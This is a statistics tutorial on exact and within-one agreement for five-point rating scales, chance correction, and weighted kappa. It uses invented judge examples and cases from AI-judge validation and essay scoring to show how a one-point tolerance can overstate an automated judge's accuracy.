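# Exact and within-one-point agreement on five-point scales, and what a one-point tolerance hides

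## What five-point labels are and how agreement on them is counted

Exact agreement and within-one agreement measure how consistently two annotators label the same items on an ordered scale. Exact agreement is the share of items to which both annotators give the same label. Within-one agreement, also called exact-plus-adjacent agreement, is the share of items whose two labels differ by at most one point. Educational testers used both measures long before language models existed. Researchers who evaluate AI systems now use them to check models that label text in place of people.

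Suppose an annotator rates how harmful a chatbot's replies are, giving each one a number from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). A 2 might cover a careless remark, a 3 advice that could do limited damage, and a 4 effective help with something dangerous. Evaluators call the written criteria for such levels a rubric.

Statisticians call labels of this kind ordinal because the order of the categories is known but the spacing between them is not. A reply at 4 is worse than a reply at 3, but nothing in the rubric makes the step from 3 to 4 as large as the step from 1 to 2. The digits only name the ordered categories, and other names would work too. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), for which a language model rated the moral intensity of acts, starts its five levels at −2, for extreme harm or grave criminality. Other scales use words. An average label of 2.4 is hard to interpret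 because computing it treats all the steps as equal. Using a one-point tolerance involves a similar assumption, because confusing 1 with 2 and confusing 4 with 5 both count as agreement, even if one mistake would do more harm than the other.

Short scales have some evidence behind them. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a panel of twelve people with a panel of six language models on several grading scales, and found the closest match between people and models on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on a scale from 0 to 10. (The better scale has six points, so the result is only indirect support for five.)

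### Why evaluators check automated judges against people

An automated judge is an AI model that assigns labels to outputs in place of a human annotator, usually because there are too many outputs for people to read. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with the Claude assistant in one week of December 2025, to estimate how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model screened out the irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion.

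The findings then depend on the judge's accuracy, which is checked on a much smaller set of items that people have also labelled. Sharma and colleagues reported that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how safely language models act as counsellors, uses a model to score harm from 1 to 5. To check the model, human annotators judged 100 dialogues without seeing its predictions.

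*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells third-party evaluators to validate a judge's outputs against human judgements on a representative sample. Government bodies from ten members, including the European Union, developed the guidance, which leaves the choice of agreement measure to the evaluator. The sample needs to be representative because agreement depends on which items the annotators see. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argued that consistency between raters belongs to a particular set of raters on a particular instrument at a particular time, so researchers have to demonstrate it again in every study. Good results for a judge on last year's outputs therefore don't establish that it does well on this year's.

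*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, selected three measures that studies widely report: the agreement rate, Cohen's kappa (agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance) and correlation.

Agreement measures whether two annotators give the same or nearly the same label, while correlation measures whether their labels rise and fall together. If one annotator always scores two points below another, their correlation is perfect but they never agree. Stemler calls agreement consensus and correlation consistency, and notes that either can be high while the other is low. Correlation may be enough for ranking ten chatbots from safest to least safe, since a uniformly harsh judge will still put them in the right order. It is not enough when a particular label has a fixed meaning, such as "send this to a reviewer".

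Accuracy, unlike agreement, requires a reference that counts as the truth. Validation studies usually use the human label as that reference, which makes accuracy the same as exact agreement. But people disagree with each other, so the choice of reference can change the result a lot. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers one study in which the same labels from a judge reached 0.83 agreement with at least one expert but only 0.51 with the majority of experts.

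### Reading an agreement table

An agreement table counts how often each pair of labels occurs on the same item. The smallest version has two labels. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, use a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians each classify the same 20 recordings of a fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal:

| First obstetrician | Second: abnormal | Second: normal | Total |
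|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The diagonal cells, from top left to bottom right, count the recordings on which the two doctors agree, which total 6 + 11 = 17, or 85%. The other cells show the direction of the disagreement. On all three disputed recordings, the second doctor saw an abnormality and the first did not. The totals in the margins give each doctor's label distribution, the share of items to which an annotator gives each label. The first doctor called 30% of the recordings abnormal and the second called 45% abnormal.

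A five-point scale produces a table of five rows and five columns. In the tables below, rows stand for the human label and columns for the judge's. Write $n_{ij}$ for the number of items that the human labels $i$ and the judge labels $j$, and $N$ for the number of items in all. Exact agreement is the sum of the diagonal cells divided by the total:

$$\text{Exact} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{5} n_{ii}$$

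Within-one agreement adds the cells directly beside the diagonal, where the judge is one point too high or one point too low:

$$\text{Within-one} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{5} n_{ii} + \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(n_{i,i+1} + n_{i+1,i}\right)\right]$$

Exact agreement counts the items in 5 of the 25 cells, and within-one-point agreement counts the items in 13, including those 5. Within-one-point agreement can therefore never be lower than exact agreement, and the difference between them is the share of items on which the annotators are one point apart.

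A one-point tolerance also accepts fewer answers at the ends of the scale than in the middle. If the human labels an item 3, the judge matches by answering 2, 3 or 4, but if the human labels it 5, only 4 or 5 counts. Stemler notes that agreement with adjacent categories is almost always lower at the ends of a scale than in the middle. On a harm scale, the ends are the harmless outputs and the most harmful ones.

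Exact and within-one agreement can differ widely. In a validation reported in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a language model scored the structure of 135 answers on a five-level scale. Five experts supplied the human labels, which the researchers combined into one per answer. The model's score matched the combined label on 90 answers, was one level away on 43 and was further away on 2, so exact agreement was 66.7% and within-one agreement was 98.5%. A reader given only the exact figure would think the model was wrong a third of the time, while a reader given only the within-one figure would think it was almost never wrong.

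### Agreement by chance

Two annotators will agree on some items even if their labels have nothing to do with the items. Chance agreement is the proportion of items on which they would be expected to agree this way. Vanbelle and colleagues explain it by imagining that each obstetrician tosses a weighted coin for every recording, which comes up "abnormal" as often as that doctor uses the label. Both coins come up abnormal with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and both come up normal with probability 0.70 × 0.55, for a total of 0.52. The two doctors would therefore agree on about half the recordings without looking at any of them, compared with the 85% on which they did agree.

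With five labels the coin becomes a loaded five-sided die, and the calculation is otherwise the same. Let $p_i$ be the share of items that the human labels $i$, and $q_j$ the share that the judge labels $j$. If the two labelled independently of each other, the expected share of items in row $i$ and column $j$ would be the product $p_i q_j$. Chance agreement comes from putting these products in place of the observed shares in the formulas above:

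$$\text{Chance exact} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i q_i$$

$$\text{Chance within-one} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i q_i + \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(p_i q_{i+1} + p_{i+1} q_i\right)$$

Vanbelle and colleagues also describe two other definitions of chance. In one, both annotators toss fair coins. In the other, both use a coin weighted at the average of their two weights. For the obstetricians, all the definitions give a chance agreement between 0.50 and 0.53. From here on, chance agreement means the version in which each annotator keeps their own label distribution, as in Cohen's kappa.

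The chance figure depends only on the label distributions, so a high one does not show that anybody guessed. It grows when most labels cluster in one or two categories. If a human gives 70% of items a 1 and a judge gives 60% of them a 1, the top-left cell alone contributes 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, or 42 percentage points, to expected agreement.

Labels in safety data usually cluster. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes skewed label distributions as common in safety evaluation, and gives the example of settings where judges almost always answer "no" when asked whether a model refused. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of them, so a random sample of a thousand conversations would contain less than one such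 case on average.

### Three judges and 200 outputs

The following example is invented, and its labels are less skewed than the Claude data. Human annotators label 200 chatbot outputs for harm, giving 140 outputs a 1, 30 a 2, 16 a 3, 10 a 4 and 4 a 5. They consider 70% of the outputs harmless and put 7% in the top two categories. Three automated judges then label the same 200 outputs. Bold marks the diagonal in each table.

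Judge A answers 2 every time, whatever the output contains.

| Human label | A: 1 | A: 2 | A: 3 | A: 4 | A: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| 2 | 0 | **30** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

It exactly matches the human labels only on the 30 outputs that the humans also labelled 2, or 15%. The 140 outputs that the humans labelled 1 and the 16 they labelled 3 are each one point away, so the within-one count is 140 + 30 + 16 = 186, or 93%.

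Judge B answers one point below the human, except that it answers 1 where the human says 1, since the scale goes no lower.

| Human label | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | B: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **140** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| 2 | 30 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | **0** | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **0** | 4 |
| Total | 170 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 200 |

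It matches the human label exactly on 140 outputs (70%), all of them harmless. It is off by exactly one point on the other 60, so its within-one agreement is 100%, even though it never uses the label 5.

Judge C gives the human label on most outputs, but it labels ten human 1s as 3 and two human 4s as 1.

| Human label | C: 1 | C: 2 | C: 3 | C: 4 | C: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **130** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
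| 2 | 0 | **30** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | **16** | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **8** | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **4** | 4 |
| Total | 132 | 30 | 26 | 8 | 4 | 200 |

It matches the humans on 188 outputs, or 94%. Its other twelve labels are each off by more than one point, so its within-one agreement is also 94%.

| Judge | Exact agreement | Within-one agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 93% |
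| B | 70% | 100% |
| C | 94% | 94% |

Judge C is well ahead on exact agreement. On within-one agreement, Judge B has a perfect score, and Judge A is one percentage point behind Judge C, even though Judge A would give the same answers without seeing any input. Suppose a company must choose one of these judges to label its next million outputs, and plans to send every output labeled 4 or 5 to a human reviewer. Which judge should it use?

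## The case for identical labels and the case for a one-point tolerance

Exact agreement favours Judge C and within-one agreement favours Judge B, so the company's choice depends on which measure it trusts. Exam boards faced the same problem long before chatbots, when they had to decide how closely two readers of an essay must agree for the score to stand. Much of the argument for each measure comes from their work.

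### Why identical labels matter

Consensus, in Stemler's sense, rests on the idea that reasonable people who read the same rubric should be able to apply its levels in the same way. Two annotators who do so share an interpretation of what they are rating. If they don't, a 3 from one means something different from a 3 from the other.

The case for identical labels is easiest to see with categories that have no order. Stemler and Bebell had people sort school mission statements into ten main themes, including social development and civic development. If one person files a statement under social development and another under civic development, they have not nearly agreed. Stemler applies the same standard to ordered scales, where annotators must choose exactly the same level. This makes sense on a harm scale if the rubric gives each level its own definition, as the example rubric does. A company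 would probably act differently on a 3 and a 4.

Exact agreement also lets raters divide the work, because if two people apply a rubric identically, it doesn't matter which of them scores a particular item. In Stemler's example of 100 exams, one rater scores exams 1 to 35, the other scores 66 to 100, and both score the 30 in the middle to check that they still agree. Automated judging goes much further, since each of the model's labels replaces one that a person would have given. A judge that is usually within a point of the human label is not interchangeable with a person in this way, at least where the levels have separate meanings.

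Stemler says the usual guideline in the literature is that consensus estimates should reach 70%. Judge C passes easily with 94%. But Judge B also passes, with exactly 70%, even though all its matches are on harmless outputs. Stemler warns that percent agreement can be artificially high when the behaviour of interest is rare and most items fall into one category, as is the case here.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the length of the scale. Annotators have more ways to differ on a longer scale, so testing programmes set lower targets for exact agreement. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, give the operational targets as 85% on two-point scales and 60% on six-point scales.

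### Exact agreement as a pass mark in Texas

Another way to set the threshold is to require the machine to agree with people as often as two people agree with each other. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how a scoring engine and human readers marked 9.7 million written answers in the state's reading and language arts tests. The engine scored every answer, and about 28% also went to human readers, whose scores replaced the engine's. Some of these were answers that the engine had flagged as difficult or unusual, but roughly a tenth of all answers went to people at random so that the state could monitor the engine while the tests were still running.

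The engine passed on a short-answer question only if its exact agreement with the final human score was no more than 5.25 percentage points below the exact agreement between two human readers. It also had to meet one criterion based on weighted kappa and another based on average scores. Across the 16 short-answer questions, the engine matched the human score on an average of 87.1% of the random sample, while two human readers matched each other on 84.8%. The engine passed on all 16 questions. Its weakest result was on a grade 10 question, where its exact agreement was 79.5% and the human readers' was 84.1%.

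The agreement rate between human readers changes how an engine's rate should be judged. On one grade 4 question, two human readers gave the same score to only 67.9% of answers, so they would have failed a 70% rule. The engine reached 72.4% on that question, which looks mediocre on its own but is higher than the human figure.

Averages can mislead here too, as the Texas results show. Eight of the questions were worth one point and eight were worth two. The engine's exact agreement ran from 93.4% to 98.2% on the one-point questions and from 72.4% to 82.0% on the two-point questions, so no question had an agreement rate within five percentage points of the 87.1% average. Stemler recommends reporting the minimum, maximum and median whenever there are several items or pairs of raters.

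The comparison may favor the engine slightly. When two readers disagreed about a short answer, an expert decided the final score. The agency compared the engine with that final score, but it compared the readers with each other using their original scores. The random sample also included some answers used to train the engine. In a smaller sample that the developers had kept out of training, the grade 10 question failed, with 77.0% agreement, compared with the same human figure of 84.1%.

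Exact agreement is really the only option on these questions. Any two scores on a one-point question are within a point of each other, so within-one agreement would be 100% even if the readers scored at random. Both measures can be used on a five-point scale, but exact agreement counts a 3 against a 4 as the same failure as a 1 against a 5. Judge C missed twelve labels, and two of those misses were outputs that humans rated 4 and the judge rated 1. If all twelve had been only one point off, its exact agreement would still have been 94%, although the size of the misses would matter to anyone choosing a judge.

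### Why testers accept a one-point difference

People who defend the tolerance argue that quality and harm vary gradually, and that no rubric can describe every borderline case. An essay with good ideas in a poor order may fall between a 2 and a 3, and two careful readers can give it different scores without either having misunderstood anything.

Stemler describes the training needed to remove these differences and reach exact agreement as time-consuming and labour-intensive, and lists it among the method's disadvantages. He also cites a warning from Linacre, a measurement specialist, that training people into a forced consensus may make their ratings less independent of each other and so threaten the validity of the scores. Suppose two essay readers practise together until their scores always match, and they do it by both counting paragraphs. An exam board would learn very little about the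 essays from their agreement.

Figures from Australia fit the defenders' description. ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015) reports a trial that the country's curriculum and assessment authority ran on its national literacy test. Two people independently marked just over a thousand persuasive essays on ten criteria, such as vocabulary, spelling and cohesion. On the 340 essays reserved for validation, the two markers gave identical scores to between 55.6% and 71.8%, depending on the criterion. They differed by one point on 28% to 43%, and by more than one point on at most 4.1%.

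The markers seem to have followed the rubric better than the exact figures alone suggest, because markers who had misread a criterion should have produced more gaps wider than one point. The best argument for the tolerance is that it separates large errors from small ones, and large errors are the most likely to mean that a reader or a model has misunderstood the task.

### Combining adjacent scores

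In essay scoring, the tolerance also determines whether an essay gets another reading. When Texas sends an essay to human readers, two people score its ideas from 0 to 3 and its conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, from 0 to 2. If their scores on a dimension are equal or one point apart, the state adds them. If they are further apart, an expert reads the essay and the state doubles the expert's score. For ideas, a 2 and a 3 make 5. With a 1 and a 3, the essay goes to the expert, and if the expert gives it a 2, the final score is 4.

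The same tests use a stricter rule for short answers, under which any difference between two readers goes to an expert. Applying that rule to essays would have given experts much more work. In the random sample, two human readers gave an essay the same score between 59.6% and 73.5% of the time, depending on the grade and the dimension, so experts would have had to settle over a quarter of the scores even in the best case.

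Under the essay rule, a one-point disagreement still affects the total, since a 2 and a 3 make 5, while two 2s make 4 and two 3s make 6. Evaluators who use automated judges keep the tolerance but usually drop the second reader after validation. If the judge then gives a 3 where people would have given a 4, there is no second score to combine with it, and no expert steps in when the gap is wider. A one-point error is therefore more serious than in an exam, where the rule is meant to limit its effect.

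Adding two readings also turns the conventions score into a five-level scale, from 0 to 4, and the engine's results on this scale show what exact agreement can miss. In the random sample the engine matched the human total on 59.1% of grade 8 essays and 58.8% of grade 10 essays, which looks like the same performance. But it was two or more points away on 7.0% of the grade 8 essays and on 11.5% of the grade 10 essays. With more than 36,000 essays in each grade, chance is not a plausible explanation. (Two points on this scale amount to one full level of the original rubric, because each level counts twice. Even these errors may therefore be smaller than a two-point error on an ordinary scale from 1 to 5.)

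### How the figures look in the Australian trial

Reports use "adjacent agreement" in two ways, and confusing them can make a result look far better or worse than it is. In the Texas and Australian documents, it is the share of items scored exactly one point apart, so a good system may have a figure of 30%. Tian and colleagues also count exact matches, so their figures are mostly above 95%. The tables below give within-one agreement throughout, which for the Australian trial is the sum of the exact and adjacent rates.

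Four companies took part in the trial. Pacific Metrics, one of them, trained an engine called CRASE on 677 of the essays and then tested it on the 340 validation essays. Three of the ten criteria used five levels, from 0 to 4:

| Criterion | Who is compared | Exact agreement | Within-one agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text structure | Two human markers | 68.8% | 99.7% |
| Text structure | CRASE and first marker | 71.2% | 100% |
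| Text structure | CRASE and second marker | 69.7% | 100% |
| Persuasive devices | Two human markers | 55.6% | 98.5% |
| Persuasive devices | CRASE and first marker | 66.5% | 99.4% |
| Persuasive devices | CRASE and second marker | 66.5% | 100% |
| Cohesion | Two human markers | 71.8% | 99.7% |
| Cohesion | CRASE and first marker | 72.9% | 100% |
| Cohesion | CRASE and second marker | 69.1% | 100% |

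By exact agreement, persuasive devices were much harder for the human markers to score than cohesion (55.6% against 71.8%). Under within-one agreement, that difference of 16 points shrinks to about one. The engine also has almost no room left to improve on any of the three criteria under within-one agreement, although its score still differs from a human marker's on roughly three essays in ten.

The tolerance also hides detail in the punctuation scores, which had six levels and on which the engine did worse than people. CRASE matched the first marker on 54.7% of essays, and the second marker did so on 60.6%. With the tolerance, the figures become 97.3% and 98.0%. A six-point gap on 340 essays could be partly luck, but a reader who saw only the second pair of figures would not know to check.

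The scores also clustered, especially on cohesion. The first marker gave 58.8% of the validation essays a 2 for cohesion and 30.0% a 3. An engine that gave every essay a 2 without reading it would therefore have come within one point of that marker 94.4% of the time, close to CRASE's 100%. Exact agreement separates the two more clearly, at 58.8% for that engine and 72.9% for CRASE.

The companies knew about some of these problems. Pacific Metrics rejected versions of its engine that met its agreement requirements but never used the full range of scores, because it thought an engine should cover the range even if agreement suffers. It would also have rejected Judge B, which never uses the label 5. Measurement Incorporated, another of the four, wrote that perfect and adjacent agreement depend heavily on the scale and on how the true scores are distributed. It reported them anyway because its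 clients were used to them, but it tuned its own engine to quadratic weighted kappa.

### Language models as school graders

Tian and colleagues applied the same measures to language models. They had four models from 2025 score 822 answers that school students had given in the Massachusetts state tests between 2021 and 2025. Trained readers had already given each answer an official score. Each model received the question, the official rubric and sample answers at different score levels. Most of the mathematics questions used five levels, from 0 to 4, while the science questions used various scales.

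| Model | Maths: exact | Maths: within one | Science: exact | Science: within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 99.3% | 58.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.1% | 98.1% | 54.9% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 99.0% | 58.4% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.9% | 97.0% | 54.4% | 95.6% |

In mathematics, the best and worst models are 30 percentage points apart on exact agreement and 2.3 points apart on within-one agreement. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also swap order between the two measures, though only a handful of answers decide their order on within-one agreement. The number of answers behind each figure also varies (in science, 158 for GPT-5 and 255 for Claude Haiku 4.5), so small differences between models mean little.

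The authors explain why they report adjacent agreement at all. On rubrics that give partial credit, they write, a one-point discrepancy often reflects "acceptable variance in subjective interpretation" and not a fundamental scoring error. They add that disagreements in their data mostly fell on neighbouring scores, and they take this as a sign that the models were unsure about borderline answers but had understood what the questions tested. (Five of the nine authors are affiliated with Colleague AI, an education company, and so may have an interest in a favourable reading.)

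This reasoning is plausible in general but fits the mathematics results rather badly. Tian and colleagues attribute the high agreement in mathematics to graders being able to check procedures and solutions, which leaves less room for interpretation than an essay does. Interpretation should matter most in English, where the models' exact agreement fell as low as 26%. But the tables for English don't report adjacent agreement, so they can't show how many of the mismatches there were within one point.

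Neighbouring scores can also come from a systematic error. Claude Sonnet 4 was exactly one point away from the human score on about 43% of the mathematics answers. If half of those scores were too high and half too low, borderline answers would be a natural explanation. If nearly all were too low, the model would be grading more harshly than the humans, and students would lose marks. Within-one agreement is the same in both cases. Tian and colleagues suspect that this model's scoring did differ systematically from the human readers' scoring. Judge B is the extreme case, with all 60 of its errors one point too low.

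The tolerance may also reward caution, because it accepts more labels in the middle of a scale than at the ends. Tian and colleagues review a study of 463 master's-level exam answers in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave more medium scores and fewer extreme ones than the teachers did, and they report that other studies found the same pattern. Newer models may behave differently, but if one still favors middle scores, within-one agreement will overstate how well it grades.

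### The T index

Defenders of the tolerance can reply that chance agreement is a solvable problem, and they have had a correction of their own for fifty years. It is called the T index. It grew out of a 1972 paper by Lawlis and Lu, who let researchers decide in advance how far apart two ratings could be and still count as agreement. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater reliability and agreement of subjective judgments*, reviewed it together with other measures for counselling psychologists. Let $N$ be the number of items, $N_1$ the number on which the annotators agree within the chosen tolerance, and $P$ the probability that they would agree on an item by chance:

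$$T = \frac{N_1 - NP}{N - NP}$$

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, so T is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. The value of T depends on how $P$ is calculated.

The simplest assumption is that chance annotators use every label equally often. Each of the 25 cells in the agreement table is then equally likely, and since 13 of them count as within one point, $P$ is 13/25, or 52%. For the 200 outputs in the example, chance would supply 104 agreements. Judge A has 186, so its score is

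$$T = \frac{186 - 104}{200 - 104} = \frac{82}{96} \approx 0.85$$

That is a very good score for a judge that answers 2 every time. Judge C gets 0.88 and Judge B gets 1. The correction can't change the judges' ranking, because $P$ is 52% for every judge on a five-point scale. It subtracts the same amount from each score and divides by the same amount, which only spreads the scores out.

The T index is misleading here because its chance figure assumes that the humans and the judge use all five labels equally often, and neither did in the example. Humans gave 93% of the outputs a 1, 2 or 3, all within one point of the 2 that Judge A always gives. If they had given each label to 40 of the 200 outputs, Judge A would have been within a point on 120, and its T would have been 0.17. That is still too high for a judge that gives every output the same label, but low enough to warn a reader.

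A judge can also score well on a chance-corrected measure of exact agreement without reading the outputs. Gwet (2008) describes Holley and Guilford's G-index, which sets chance agreement at $1/q$ for a scale with $q$ categories, or 20% for five labels. A judge that called all 200 outputs harmless would match the humans on 70% of them and get a G-index of 0.63.

Both corrections would work better on a sample with roughly equal numbers of outputs at each level, which evaluators can sometimes arrange by selecting more of the harmful ones. On a sample with the usual skew, evaluators have to calculate chance agreement from the labels the annotators actually used. Judge A's expected within-one agreement is then 93%, the same as its observed agreement, so its corrected score falls from 0.85 to 0.

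## The case for correcting for chance and weighting by distance

Judge A's score fell to 0 once chance agreement was calculated from the labels that the humans and the judge actually gave. In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen turned this kind of correction into a general measure, now known as Cohen's kappa. In 1968 he added weights, so that a miss by three points could count for more than a miss by one. Supporters of kappa agree with essay testers that near misses are better than wide ones, but they object to raw percentages, which don't show how much agreement the two label distributions would have produced by chance.

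### Cohen's kappa

Write $P_o$ for the exact agreement observed and $P_e$ for the exact agreement expected by chance. The difference $P_o - P_e$ is the agreement above chance. It can be at most $1 - P_e$, which happens when the annotators agree on every item. Kappa is the first quantity divided by the second:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The values read like those of the T index, and a negative kappa means the annotators agree less often than chance predicts.

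Judge B gives 85% of the outputs a 1, 8% a 2, 5% a 3 and 2% a 4. The humans' shares for labels 1 to 5 are 70%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2%. Chance agreement is therefore

$$P_e = 0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.08 + 0.08 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.612$$

Judge B's exact agreement is 0.70, which is 0.088 above chance out of a possible 0.388, so its kappa is 0.23. Judge C's exact agreement is 0.94 and its chance agreement is 0.497, so its kappa is 0.88.

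Judge A's kappa is exactly 0, as is that of any judge that gives every output the same label. Judge A always answers 2, so its label distribution is 100% at 2 and 0% elsewhere. The expected share of outputs in row $i$ of column 2 is therefore $p_i$, the share that the humans labelled $i$, which is also the observed share. The expected and observed tables are identical, so there is no agreement above chance. The judge that calls all 200 outputs harmless, which had a G-index of 0.63, also has a kappa of 0.

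The chance correction removes only the agreement that the label distributions explain. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, point out that kappa assumes the raters work independently and can be inflated when they influence each other. For example, if human annotators see the judge's label before choosing their own, a high kappa may only show that they tend to go along with it.

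### Weighting errors by distance

Like exact agreement, Cohen's kappa ignores the size of an error. Weighted kappa changes this, and it is easiest to derive by rewriting kappa in terms of disagreement:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - P_o}{1 - P_e}$$

The numerator is the share of items on which the annotators disagreed, and the denominator is the share on which they would disagree by chance. For Judge B these are 0.300 and 0.388, so it disagreed with the humans 77% as often as chance predicts, and kappa is again 0.23.

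Now give each cell of the agreement table a weight $v_{ij}$ that reflects how serious it is for the judge to answer $j$ when the human answers $i$. Matches get a weight of 0. Weighted kappa compares the average weight observed with the average weight expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_{ij}\, n_{ij}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_{ij}\, p_i q_j}$$

Weighted kappa equals Cohen's original kappa when every mismatch has a weight of 1. Only the ratios between weights affect the result. As de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) note in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number makes no difference because that number cancels out.

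The two usual choices are linear weights, $|i - j|$, and quadratic weights, $(i - j)^2$. For five categories they are:

$$V_{\text{linear}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 2 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 & 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad V_{\text{quadratic}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 4 & 9 & 16 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 & 9 \\ 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 \\ 9 & 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 16 & 9 & 4 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

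Labelling a 5 as a 1 counts four times as much as a one-point miss under linear weights and sixteen times as much under quadratic weights. Kappa with quadratic weights is usually shortened to QWK.

Li and colleagues write the same weights as partial credit. On a five-point scale, a label that is $d$ points off gets $1 - d/4$ under linear weights and $1 - (d/4)^2$ under quadratic weights. A one-point miss therefore gets 0.75 under linear weights and 0.94 under quadratic weights, and a two-point miss gets 0.50 and 0.75. Quadratic weights give more credit for every miss except a four-point one, and QWK is usually higher than linear kappa, but not always, because the same partial credit also applies when calculating chance agreement.

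Li and colleagues found both patterns when they re-analysed a study in which radiologists used three ordered categories to record how liver tumours had responded to treatment. One radiologist, compared with the reference standard on 31 cases, had an unweighted kappa of 0.57, a linear kappa of 0.67 and a QWK of 0.75. For a second radiologist, on another set of 31 cases, the corresponding values fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20 and 0.18. The original study had reported 0.63 and 0.30 for these comparisons. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret when its weights aren't reported. Li and colleagues recommend giving both the linear and the quadratic value when some disagreements matter more than others.

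### A kappa for within-one agreement

Within-one agreement is also a form of weighted agreement, with a disagreement weight of 0 on the diagonal and beside it and 1 everywhere else:

$$V_{\text{within-one}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Cohen's formula works with any such matrix, so it can be used to calculate a kappa for within-one agreement. *Agreement for Ordinal, Interval, & Ratio Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook on agreement measures, also presents weighted coefficients that work with predefined or custom weights. The within-one kappa is the T index with chance agreement calculated from the labels the annotators used.

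The next table gives each judge's average disagreement weight, as observed and as expected by chance. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weight to the expected weight.

| Judge | Weights | Observed | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unweighted | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.00 |
| A | Linear | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.00 |
| A | Quadratic | 1.160 | 1.160 | 0.00 |
| A | Within-one | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.00 |
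| B | Unweighted | 0.300 | 0.388 | 0.23 |
| B | Linear | 0.300 | 0.666 | 0.55 |
| B | Quadratic | 0.300 | 1.441 | 0.79 |
| B | Within-one | 0.000 | 0.186 | 1.00 |
| C | Unweighted | 0.060 | 0.503 | 0.88 |
| C | Linear | 0.130 | 0.880 | 0.85 |
| C | Quadratic | 0.290 | 1.931 | 0.85 |
| C | Within-one | 0.060 | 0.256 | 0.77 |

Chance correction shows that Judge A performs poorly under all four sets of weights, including the within-one weights that had given it 93% agreement. This is the strongest argument for kappa over raw percentages, because a company with only the kappa column would never choose Judge A.

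Correcting for chance does not reveal Judge B's errors under the within-one weights. All of those errors are one point wide, and the matrix gives them a weight of 0. Observed disagreement is therefore 0, and kappa is 1 whatever the level of chance agreement, unless that is also perfect, in which case kappa is undefined. The correction changes the measure's zero point, but not which differences count as errors. The same result holds for any judge that is never more than one point off, even if it is always off in the same direction.

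Judge B's other three values come from the same observed disagreement, 0.300, since a one-point error has a weight of 1 in each case. Its kappa rises from 0.23 to 0.79 only because the expected disagreement increases. Independent annotators with these label distributions would sometimes be two, three or four points apart, and weighting those gaps more heavily raises the kappa of a judge that avoids them. Judge C's values hardly change because its errors are all two or three points wide, so its observed disagreement rises along with the expected disagreement.

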